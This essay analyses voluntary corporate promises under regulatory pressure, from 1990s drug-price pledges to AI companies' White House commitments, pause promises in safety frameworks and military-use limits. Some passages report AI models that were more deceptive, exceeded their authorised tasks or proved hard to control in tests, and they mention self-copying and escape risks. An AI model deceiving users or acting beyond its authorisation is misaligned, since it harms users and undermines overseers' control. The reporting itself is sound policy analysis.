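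## Voluntary promises made to prevent a law

The FDA can insist on a promise because a drug maker can't sell a drug without its approval. Legislators can also get promises just by seeming likely to pass a law. A company that wants to prevent the law gives up some profit in advance, hoping legislators will see less need to act. Such promises should weaken as the threat of a law fades. The most detailed evidence, from drug prices in the 1990s, only partly supports this prediction.

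### What a threat is worth

Suppose legislators propose a law that would cost the battery firm 100 a month, where 1 is again the profit on one battery. If the firm does nothing, the law has a 60% chance of passing, so its expected cost is 60 a month. To prevent the law, the firm promises to inspect every battery twice, which costs 40 a month. This is worthwhile while the threat lasts. Then an election brings in legislators who care little about battery fires, and the chance of a law falls to 10%. The firm is now spending 40 a month to avoid an expected cost of 10.

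Segerson and Miceli (1997) modelled this kind of bargain between a regulator and a polluter in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*. They found that with a single polluter, some agreement always leaves both sides better off, and that the polluter generally agrees to a larger cut in pollution when a law is more likely. Their result concerns what a company initially agrees to, not whether it later complies.

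In an industry of several firms, each firm may also be tempted to quit while the others keep the promise. Suppose five battery makers face the same law and can stop it if all five pay for the extra inspections. If only one quits, the chance of a law might rise only to 20%, so the quitter faces an expected cost of 20 and saves 40. But if all five quit, the chance returns to 60% and each is worse off than if they had all kept the promise. Segerson and Miceli found that this temptation to free-ride can make a voluntary agreement less likely.

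In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) argued that companies can head off a law by voluntarily doing less than it would require, because consumers would have to spend effort and money informing themselves, organising and lobbying to get it. Companies needn't do anything if organising is so hard that no campaign will come. If it is very easy, satisfying consumers may cost companies more than fighting the campaign. Between those extremes, companies restrain themselves, and they do less as organising gets harder.

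In this model too, firms free-ride on one another. They can sustain small sacrifices without coordinating, because each firm knows that the law will pass if it doesn't do its part. For larger sacrifices, they may need to act together. Maxwell and colleagues therefore favoured letting rivals coordinate on cutting pollution, which competition law might otherwise discourage.

Maxwell and colleagues also concluded that consumers end up better off when companies act voluntarily to prevent a law than if consumers had fought for it. This depends on some assumptions about lobbying and, more importantly here, on companies being unable to reverse their voluntary steps. A company in the model might build a cleaner process into its factory, or sell an environmental group the right to forbid clear-cut logging. Maxwell and colleagues noted that a step the company could reverse would have no strategic effect.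 Consumers would expect the company to resume polluting once the campaign ended, so they would campaign anyway.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary programmes by companies made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation, especially when every company in an industry joined. When a promise makes a law less likely, the company has less reason to keep it.

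### Toxic chemicals

Pollution data support the claim that companies restrain themselves more when a law looks more likely. Starting in 1987, American factories had to disclose their releases of more than 400 toxic chemicals. Maxwell and colleagues tracked 17 of these chemicals that the government did not otherwise regulate and found that total releases fell 40% between 1987 and 1992.

The researchers used membership of two conservation groups to measure the threat of a law in each state, since people who have already organised can more easily press for one. One extra member per thousand residents was associated with releases per dollar of industrial output about 5% below the average. Because people who dislike pollution may choose to live in clean states, the researchers replaced actual membership with membership predicted from factors such as education and voting. But educated states may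 have cleaner factories for reasons unrelated to the threat of a law.

In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to halve their releases of 17 chemicals by 1995, with no penalty for refusing. Releases fell by 42% between 1991 and 1994, compared with 22% for the other chemicals on the disclosure list. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that companies may have taken the request as a warning that regulation was coming.

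We can't learn much from this about what happens when the threat of a law fades. A factory owner who has paid for cleaner equipment may have little to gain by removing it, whereas a company that has lowered a price can raise it again overnight.

### Merck's pledge and the 4.2% increase

In 1990, as American politicians began to complain about the price of medicines, the drug maker Merck pledged not to raise its prices faster than inflation. No other major company joined it, and the next year Merck publicly criticized its competitors for large increases. Then Bill Clinton won the presidency on a promise to reform health care. In January 1993 he put Hillary Clinton in charge of a task force, and that spring the press heard that it was considering price controls. During the year that the task force and the White House spent preparing the plan, drug companies' shares fell by more than 40% relative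 to the market.

By March 1993, nine companies had made pledges like Merck's. Their trade group, the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, wanted to turn these into an agreement with independent audits and a way to deal with companies that broke it. Antitrust law normally bars competitors from agreeing on prices, so the association asked the Justice Department for an exemption. It said the arrangement would be temporary and would end if Clinton's plan became law, but did not say what would happen if the plan failed. The Justice Department refused on October 1.

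Ellison and Wolfram (2006), in *Coordinating on Lower Prices*, tested whether the threat of legislation had changed companies' prices. They collected the monthly list prices of 106 of the best-selling prescription drugs from 1989 to 1996, along with the prices buyers actually paid for almost all antibiotics.

Because the whole industry faced the threat at once, the study used two measures of which companies had most to fear. One was the average time left on a company's patents, weighted by sales, because a company with many profitable years ahead would sacrifice more now to protect them. The other was the share of a company's sales that came from drugs used mainly by the elderly, whose insurance programme, Medicare, gave the government an easy way to influence prices. The average company had 5.7 years left on its patents and made 36% of its sales from these drugs. Merck had more to lose than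 the average company on both measures, at 7.1 years and 58%.

During the six months that the Justice Department was considering the request, companies changed 162 of the 663 list prices in the sample (most drugs come in several strengths and sizes, each with its own price). Of those changes, 82 were increases of 4.2%, rounded to the nearest tenth of a percent. No earlier half-year had more than two increases of that size, and prices had tended to rise by round numbers such as 5%.

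The choice of 4.2% is odd, because the pledges referred to inflation, and the annual rise in consumer prices had not been above 4% since July 1991. The only match Ellison and Wolfram could find was the rise in drug makers' own prices during 1992, which the trade association's president had quoted in a speech in March. The companies may have been limiting their price increases to the previous year's rate. A company could still have kept its pledge by raising other prices less or giving larger discounts, since the association's proposal covered prices after discounts.

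Ellison and Wolfram call this collusion, a strange kind in which companies seem to have agreed to charge less than they otherwise would. The companies may not have needed an agreement, because each could have chosen a figure from a widely heard speech, knowing that others would too. The Federal Trade Commission later investigated whether the pledges were price fixing.

Companies' pricing may have been linked to their political vulnerability. Those that sold more to the elderly were more likely to raise prices by 4.2% in 1993, though this estimate was statistically significant only at the 10% level. The link is more convincing because the same kind of company tended to raise prices by more than this in 1992. Patent length made no clear difference to pricing, but companies with long patents increased their political donations the most, so they may have chosen a different way to influence the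 government.

Buyers gained less than the list prices suggest. Antibiotic prices after discounts varied less across drugs in the six months to October 1993 than in any other half-year, but only slightly less than in the previous six months. Ellison and Wolfram considered the possibility that companies cared mostly about appearances, since the public could see list prices but not discounts. Alternatively, the companies may have meant to restrain the prices people paid but found this hard to do across thousands of separate negotiations.

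### What prices did after the plan failed

Clinton's plan, published in September 1993, relied on Medicare to bargain for discounts and did not include price controls. Political support peaked in October and then declined, and Congress shelved the plan in September 1994. If the threat alone had held prices down, they should have risen faster after that. The antibiotic data, which exclude the most extreme 1% of changes at either end, show no such acceleration.

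| Six months ending | Average change in antibiotic prices | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| October 1991 | +1.64% | Merck alone has pledged |
| April 1992 | +1.08% | Presidential campaign under way |
| October 1992 | −0.46% | Clinton close to winning the presidency |
| April 1993 | +0.30% | Task force at work; more companies pledge |
| October 1993 | +0.10% | Justice Department considers the request |
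| April 1994 | −0.51% | Support for the plan declines |
| October 1994 | −0.21% | Congress shelves the plan |
| April 1995 | −0.72% | Threat largely gone |
| October 1995 | −0.40% | Threat largely gone |
| April 1996 | −0.86% | Threat largely gone |

Ellison and Wolfram found "little evidence" that the companies most affected by politics had sped up their price increases afterwards. In 1995 and 1996, the companies that sold most to the elderly did raise their list prices somewhat faster than the rest, as if to catch up, but the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance, while those with long patents continued to raise prices more slowly.

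The companies may have been keeping their word, or a different constraint may have replaced the political threat. Insurers were paying a growing share of drug bills and bargaining hard over them. Between 1990 and 1996, the share of retail drug sales paid for by private insurers and other third parties, not counting the Medicaid programme for people on low incomes, rose from 28% to 57%. A company that can't get a higher price from its customers gives up nothing by promising not to charge one. In the terms used for the battery firm, the pledges may have become slack again just as the political threat disappeared. This would also explain why antibiotic prices had already stopped rising by October 1992, before the task force existed.

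The threat may also have partly remained, since a sharp rise in prices could have brought the reformers back. Ellison and Wolfram's data can't separate these explanations. They do show that a promise made under threat can outlast the threat, but it would be a mistake to credit the promise alone. Spending on research also grew more slowly during the debate, and Ellison and Wolfram warn that patients may have gained from lower prices at the expense of people who would fall ill later.

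### Drug-price promises with an end date

More recent pledges on drug prices have often had an end date. In July 2018, President Trump attacked Pfizer on Twitter for raising its prices. The next day Pfizer agreed to reverse the increases until the end of the year or until the president's plan to lower drug prices took effect, whichever came first. Several competitors, including Novartis, promised not to raise prices again that year.

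In November, Pfizer announced that it would raise the prices of 41 drugs in January, most of them by 5%. Its promise had expired under its own terms, but the political pressure continued. A month earlier, the administration had proposed tying what Medicare pays for some drugs to prices abroad. Pfizer seems to have wanted relief from one public attack, which it got with six months of restraint.

In 2025 the US government threatened drug makers with tariffs on imported medicines. That September, Pfizer agreed to give Medicaid prices comparable to those in other rich countries in exchange for a three-year reprieve. By mid-January 2026, 16 of the 17 companies that Trump had written to about their prices had made deals. These deals left companies considerable freedom over list prices, and at the start of 2026 drug makers, including Pfizer, were planning to raise the list prices of at least 350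 medicines. Pfizer's Medicaid prices after the reprieve ends, in 2028 on the original schedule, will be better evidence of whether its restraint can outlast the pressure.

### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made promises to the White House in July 2023, when Congress and regulators were starting to discuss rules for the technology. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined a year later. The companies' promises included letting outsiders test their models for dangers, protecting the files that contain a model (its weights) from theft, and paying people who reported flaws.

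Like the drug makers' proposal in 1993, these commitments were meant to be replaced by law. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force, but did not say what they would do if a law became less likely. President Biden's executive order on AI followed in October 2023, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* points out that the commitments themselves were not undone.

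A promise that has not been renounced may have survived only in a weak sense. A company has little reason to renounce a promise publicly when it can leave it in place and do less to keep it, particularly if the wording is vague. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* found this problem after only a year. OpenAI's rewards for reporting flaws excluded flaws in its models. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger the commitments had mentioned. Meta replied that it tested whether models could carry out cyberattacks unaided, which could be a precursor to self-copying. The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer that a rewards programme that left out many problems with models would arguably still comply with the commitments.

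Biden's order was still in force at the time, so a fading threat of a law can't explain those early failures. The companies had promised little that anyone could check and may never have intended to do much more.

### What the scores can and cannot show

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the most thorough assessment. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 companies. Two researchers independently scored every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. The average score was 52%, according to the published abstract. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

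Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect. Others may have had good security but kept the details private to avoid helping thieves. A low score means that a company had not published evidence of keeping its promise, but it may still have kept it.

Companies did best on the promises that required the least of them. All 16 reported what their models could do, which helps them sell the models. The average score for labelling AI-made sound and images was 92%, but half the companies got full marks only because they made no models of that kind. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. None of the 16 met the researchers' standard for helping citizens understand the technology, although that would seem to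 be cheap, so cost doesn't explain all the results.

The first seven signatories scored an average of 69%, and the eight that joined in September scored an average of 45%. The researchers suspect that the first group's normal business already fitted the commitments better. If so, part of that group's higher score reflects what those companies would have done without promising anything. Downs and colleagues identified the same problem in states' compliance with treaties.

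We can't tell from these scores whether the companies' efforts declined, because nobody had scored them on the same indicators in 2023. They could have reached the average of 52% at the end of 2024 by improving from 30% or slipping from 80%. Transformer's findings from the previous summer can't be used as a baseline, because they cover fewer companies and fewer questions. We also can't tell what happens when the threat of a law fades, because the evidence stops three weeks before Trump revoked Biden's order.

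The scores could still become a useful baseline. The researchers published all 480 with their reasons and sources, so someone could score the same companies again. But a lower score might only mean that companies had become more secretive, and a higher one might come from new disclosure laws in California or the European Union. Repeating the scoring would be most informative for promises that no law covers and that have become more expensive to keep.

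### The 2026 White House accord

On September 29, 2026, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a new set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

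The deadlines improve on the 2023 promises because outsiders should be able to tell whether a company has hired an auditor. But large AI developers can easily afford an auditor, and some already have safety teams, so meeting the December deadline will be little evidence of what they would give up to keep a commitment. The auditors could also be in place a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. If the January standards are vague, a company could comply with them as easily as with the 2023 promise to reward people who report flaws. Keeping the accord will start to become expensive when an auditor objects to a model that a company is ready to sell.

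## Pause promises as AI models approached their danger thresholds

The White House commitments included promises by AI companies to test and protect their models, but no promise to stop building them. Several companies made that harder promise in their own safety frameworks, saying they would stop training or releasing models if one gained a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, before the right safeguards were ready.

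A pause promise costs very little while models are far below the threshold. Its expected cost is the chance that a model will cross the threshold before the safeguards are ready, multiplied by the length of the pause and the profit lost each month. Suppose a young company puts the chance at 2% and would lose $10 million a month during a six-month pause. The expected cost is $1.2 million. Three years later, the chance is 50%, and each month of delay would cost $500 million because the company has far more customers and several close rivals who could take them. The expected cost is now $1.5 billion. These figures are invented, but a real company's expected cost could rise in the same way even if its promise stayed the same.

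### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its own models at ASL-2. The stricter ASL-3 safeguards applied to models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help.

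Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to make them safe. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, the company called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy. It also expected the main ASL-3 requirements to become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two.

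Anthropic measured a model's danger against what people could already find with search engines and textbooks, and it excluded other companies' AI models from that baseline. It wrote in a footnote that if rival models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It said it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

Anthropic said much less about the levels above ASL-3. When it announced the policy, it warned that ASL-4 safeguards might depend on unsolved research problems. It had therefore promised to stop unless it could build safeguards that might prove impossible, and nobody in 2023 could have estimated how long such a pause would last.

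### The first threshold

In the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic said what it would do if a model lacked the safeguards it needed. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards and the company had neither those nor an equally good temporary measure, it would take the model off the market and offer a weaker one. If it couldn't protect the model from theft, it would delete the model's weights and pause training any model at least as capable. It expected to need these steps only rarely.

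The same revision loosened the tests that could lead to a pause. Anthropic had specified the tests in advance, but now its staff would assemble whatever evidence they thought best, and the chief executive and another senior official would then decide. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critical commentary, described the new version as "more subjective, qualitative, and ambiguous" and pointed out that a chief executive has a huge incentive to release models. However, if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold, the revision required it to act as though the model had crossed it.

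In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says that when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards as a precaution, and that it did so "at reasonable costs". In 2024 it had estimated that ASL-3 security would require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks. That is a real sacrifice for a growing company, though Anthropic would presumably have paid for some of that security anyway to protect its most valuable files from theft. Because the safeguards were ready, the company could keep its promise without pausing.

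Anthropic cut back its promises shortly before they took effect, according to the change log in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In 2023 it had promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. In March 2025 it replaced that promise with one to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, arguing that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. In the same update it added a higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which was part of the work it had originally promised.

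Then, in the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only the most skilled insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that criminals were more likely to trick a public model into helping them. That may well be right. The timing is as consistent with an honest correction as with a convenient one, because a company examines a requirement most closely when it is about to apply.

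### What version 3.0 removed

By early 2026 another threshold was close. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals, and it was already publishing such reports. Only higher levels required the more expensive safeguards.

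Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The previous May, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, also describes the original policy as a commitment to pause development if the safeguards for the next level weren't ready.

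Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two lists of safeguards. Anthropic plans to put the first in place whatever its rivals do. The second contains the measures it thinks the whole industry needs to take to keep the risk low, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The lists differ most for the most capable models. Once AI can dramatically speed up research, the industry list calls for security that could probably stop even well-funded, state-backed attackers. In its own list, Anthropic promises ambitious security research projects, records of all critical development work, and published reports. A company could do everything on Anthropic's list and still have a model that a foreign government could steal.

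Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and promised "equally or more robust measures over time". It had already built these safeguards, so by 2026 it had paid much of their cost. It removed its general promise to pause, which had not yet required it to stop anything but would have become much more expensive to keep at the higher safety levels.

Anthropic offered more information in place of that promise. It now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their dangers. It must also admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rival models are just as dangerous. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists the company's safety goals, which are "not hard commitments but rather public goals". By April, Anthropic had met two of these goals. One was to launch its security research projects, and Anthropic replaced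 it with more detailed goals for those projects.

These documents give outsiders more information about Anthropic's models than the old policy required. But Anthropic can publish a frank report about a dangerous model and keep selling it. It replaced most of its pause promise with another safeguard and kept a narrower version of the rest.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

An appendix to the new policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations involving "highly capable" models (broadly, those that could dramatically speed up AI research) and the safeguards that rivals use.

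| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no rival is close | To delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead |
| There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards reduce the risk at least as much as its rivals' do |
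| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

None of these covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. A delay is likely to lose a company the most business in that kind of race, because customers can go straight to a competitor that hasn't stopped. A company with a long lead loses fewer customers by waiting, and a company whose rivals are all careful is at less of a disadvantage. Anthropic retained its promise to delay in the situations where a delay loses the least business. It could answer that a delay also does the most good in those situations. The vaccine makers' restraint in poorer countries was ambiguous in the same way, since it cost them the least where the need was greatest.

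The burden of proof has also moved. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards when it was uncertain about a model. The 2026 policy's two promises to delay both require clear or strong evidence about what other companies are doing, so uncertainty about rivals can leave Anthropic with no duty to delay. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information and will have to use its judgment.

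In 2023 Anthropic refused to treat rivals' models as an excuse, but the 2024 version of its policy included a footnote, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, about another developer crossing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. By 2026 this possibility had become the main reason for rewriting the policy. Anthropic can now justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the danger already posed by other companies' models. If that argument plays a major role in a decision, the decision needs approval from both Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors.

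Both promises to delay depend on the definition of a highly capable model, which Anthropic has revised twice since February. In the July version, Anthropic will consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. The second test would not be met if AI tools doubled the speed of progress in a year when a chip shortage would otherwise have halved it, because overall progress would stay the same. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect runaway improvement, and a steady trend may simply continue.

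In April Anthropic clarified, in response to readers' questions, that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. The policy now adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic could keep that promise by considering a pause and deciding against it.

### Whether a lone pause would help

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe. If others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

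In 2023 Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a dangerous threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act. By its own account, it was disappointed. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and the thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, which also gave ambiguous results. More powerful models become available before such long studies finish.

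Some safeguards may also be beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND has described security against the most capable national hacking agencies as "currently not possible" and likely to need government help. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely and complied easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Karnofsky's worry about the pressure to declare models safe, described earlier, also suggests that an openly weaker policy could be more honest than a strict one.

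These are serious arguments, but Anthropic knew much of this when it made the promise. It says it recognised from the start that one company might be unable to provide the later safeguards alone. It had also considered the race to the bottom and concluded that other companies' dangerous models did not excuse its own. It learned only afterwards that governments had been slow to act. This makes a lone pause less useful, so it is a legitimate reason to reconsider.

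Anthropic had found it harder to argue that its models were safe. Evidence that the danger is smaller than feared can explain many loosened promises, but it doesn't explain this one. The cost of keeping the promise explains it much better, and Anthropic came close to saying so when it wrote that the costs of ASL-3 were reasonable but that costs at higher levels might not be.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

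In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" promises to pause unilaterally. The institute compared successive versions of the companies' frameworks, using evidence available up to June 3.

| Developer | Earlier terms | Terms in the version the institute assessed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Release only models that score "medium" or below for risk after safeguards | Halt development of a model at the "Critical" threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards, but possibly adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
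| Google DeepMind | "Put on hold" further deployment or development | No commitment to pause; external release only after an internal body accepts the remaining risk |
| Meta | "Stop" at the critical threshold; "Do not release" at the high threshold | "Develop with Mitigations" at the critical threshold; "Deploy with mitigations" at the high threshold |

OpenAI kept the most of its pause promise. It still promises to halt development at its highest threshold, and it allows itself to lower its requirements in response to a rival only if it publicly acknowledges the change, the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's.

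Google DeepMind removed its pause promise in stages, none of which looks like a dramatic reversal on its own. In the first version of its framework, the company said it "would" put work on hold. In the second, it said its response "may involve" doing so. The institute found no commitment to pause in the third.

Meta's change is harder to judge. Promising to continue only with adequate safeguards is much the same as promising to stop until they are in place. But Meta's old wording required it to stop if its safeguards turned out to be inadequate, and the new wording leaves that more open to dispute. The same revision also added loss of control over AI to the dangers Meta assesses.

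The terms about competitors could weaken one another. If one developer released a highly capable and dangerous model with poor safeguards, Anthropic's promise to match a field of careful rivals would no longer apply, and OpenAI could start adjusting its own requirements. The institute's review panel thought such terms encourage a collective race to the bottom. The terms could also strengthen one another if every leading developer were careful and could prove it, which Anthropic says it hopes will happen.

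### How far to trust the index

The finding about pause promises comes from the institute's AI Safety Index, which grades nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute's staff collected public documents and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, with no fixed formula for weighing the indicators. The institute averaged their grades.

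The institute is also an advocate, and it wants companies to treat a pause as a "genuine and unilateral red line", the kind of promise it found them abandoning. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risks and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The French developer Mistral, which got the lowest overall score, told Axios that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt.

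These objections matter more for the grades than for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the frameworks. The institute's summary of Anthropic's policy is slightly too harsh because it includes the promise to delay while Anthropic has a significant lead but omits the one that applies when all its rivals are careful.

One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, yet the panel gave its framework a B−, the highest grade of the nine. The grades covered everything in the frameworks, including how companies identify dangers and who checks their decisions. A framework can become more thorough and transparent while losing the commitment that would be most expensive to keep.

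### Restraint after the promises weakened

Companies still held models back after weakening their promises. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos in April 2026, though its policy did not require it to. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

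OpenAI gave up whatever the model would have earned that autumn, but it also had commercial reasons to withhold it, since a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product. The sacrifice was also fairly short, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. The company had continued development after stopping the earlier release. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, OpenAI said that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases.

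On November 24, Axios reported that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to control in tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said its new requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Anthropic had already given up its general promise to pause when it paused at the end of that month, as described earlier.

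Employees can make a safety promise harder for a company to break by resigning or speaking out, but they need to know what the company has found. In February Anthropic promised to share its complete Risk Reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. In July it reduced this to at least 200 employees, with lightly edited versions for the rest, because it was growing and some of the information was highly sensitive.

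Staff at both companies were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. This would be less of a sacrifice for a developer than pausing training, because it could still use the models to speed up its own research. But some of the danger would remain. Anthropic acknowledged to Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. In 2023, the company had warned that a model could be stolen or escape during internal use, and promised to pause training if it couldn't prevent this.

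## Limits on military use after governments became customers

Refusing military work costs an AI developer nothing until a defence department offers it a contract. Unlike most other customers, a government can also punish a company for keeping its promise.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all set limits on military use and later came under pressure to loosen them. Google removed its ban on weapons work, and OpenAI replaced a general ban with narrower ones. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, and lost its defence contracts as a result.

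### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google already had a military customer when it promised to limit military use of its AI, so keeping the promise had a cost from the start. Under Project Maven, it had developed AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Kelleher (2018) reports in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in April 2018 and that dozens resigned the next month. Google then reportedly agreed not to renew the contract, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*.

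On June 7, 2018, Google published a list of applications it would not pursue. These included weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It called its principles "concrete standards". But it said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, so it gave up only part of the defence market.

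Google removed the list in February 2025. In the new principles, quoted in SiliconANGLE (2025), Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with international law and human rights, among other things. Under the old list, Google could weigh benefits against risks for technologies that might cause harm in general, but not for weapons. Google now applies that kind of test to everything, so it could approve a weapon if it judged that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

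*Responsible AI*, Google's post announcing the change, gave as its main reasons that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology as pervasive as mobile phones, and that democracies needed to lead a global competition over it. Google wanted companies and governments to work together on AI that "supports national security". The competition may be a good reason to help the armed forces, but Google's old principles already allowed this in many ways, and the post doesn't explain why that was no longer enough. It also names no contract that the old list had blocked, so we can't tell how expensive the pledge had become.

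### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The rewritten policies prohibited users from harming themselves or others and still gave weapons as an example, but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI did not announce the deletion, which The Intercept revealed in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024).

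OpenAI first said it had wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply, then added that it wanted to pursue some national security work. A spokesperson told Verdict that the company was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that it was unclear whether the old policy allowed this. That uncertainty would have justified an exception for cybersecurity, but OpenAI removed the whole military category. Palazzolo pointed out in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the narrower rule could open a lucrative market, since OpenAI's models could help military analysts interpret data or write software.

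The old ban may not have restrained OpenAI much. In 2023 the company declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and Microsoft, a major defence contractor, was reselling OpenAI's tools. When OpenAI deleted the ban, the Pentagon was still exploring how it might use such models, and most of the contracts the ban would have blocked did not yet exist. A company that expected those contracts might well remove the ban before they arrived.

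In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified military work, its first such deal according to Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* The company had new limits by then, which its *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists as three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI said the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier deal for classified work, including Anthropic's.

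Outsiders doubted this. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the public should not expect any proof, and Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the claim about surveillance "misleading at best". OpenAI's own descriptions of its limit on weapons also differ. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the principle as "human responsibility for the use of force". A weapon that chose its own targets could satisfy that wording if an officer answered for the result, but it would break a rule against directing autonomous weapons.

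### Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had no general ban on military work. Its terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Judge Rita Lin treated these facts as undisputed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

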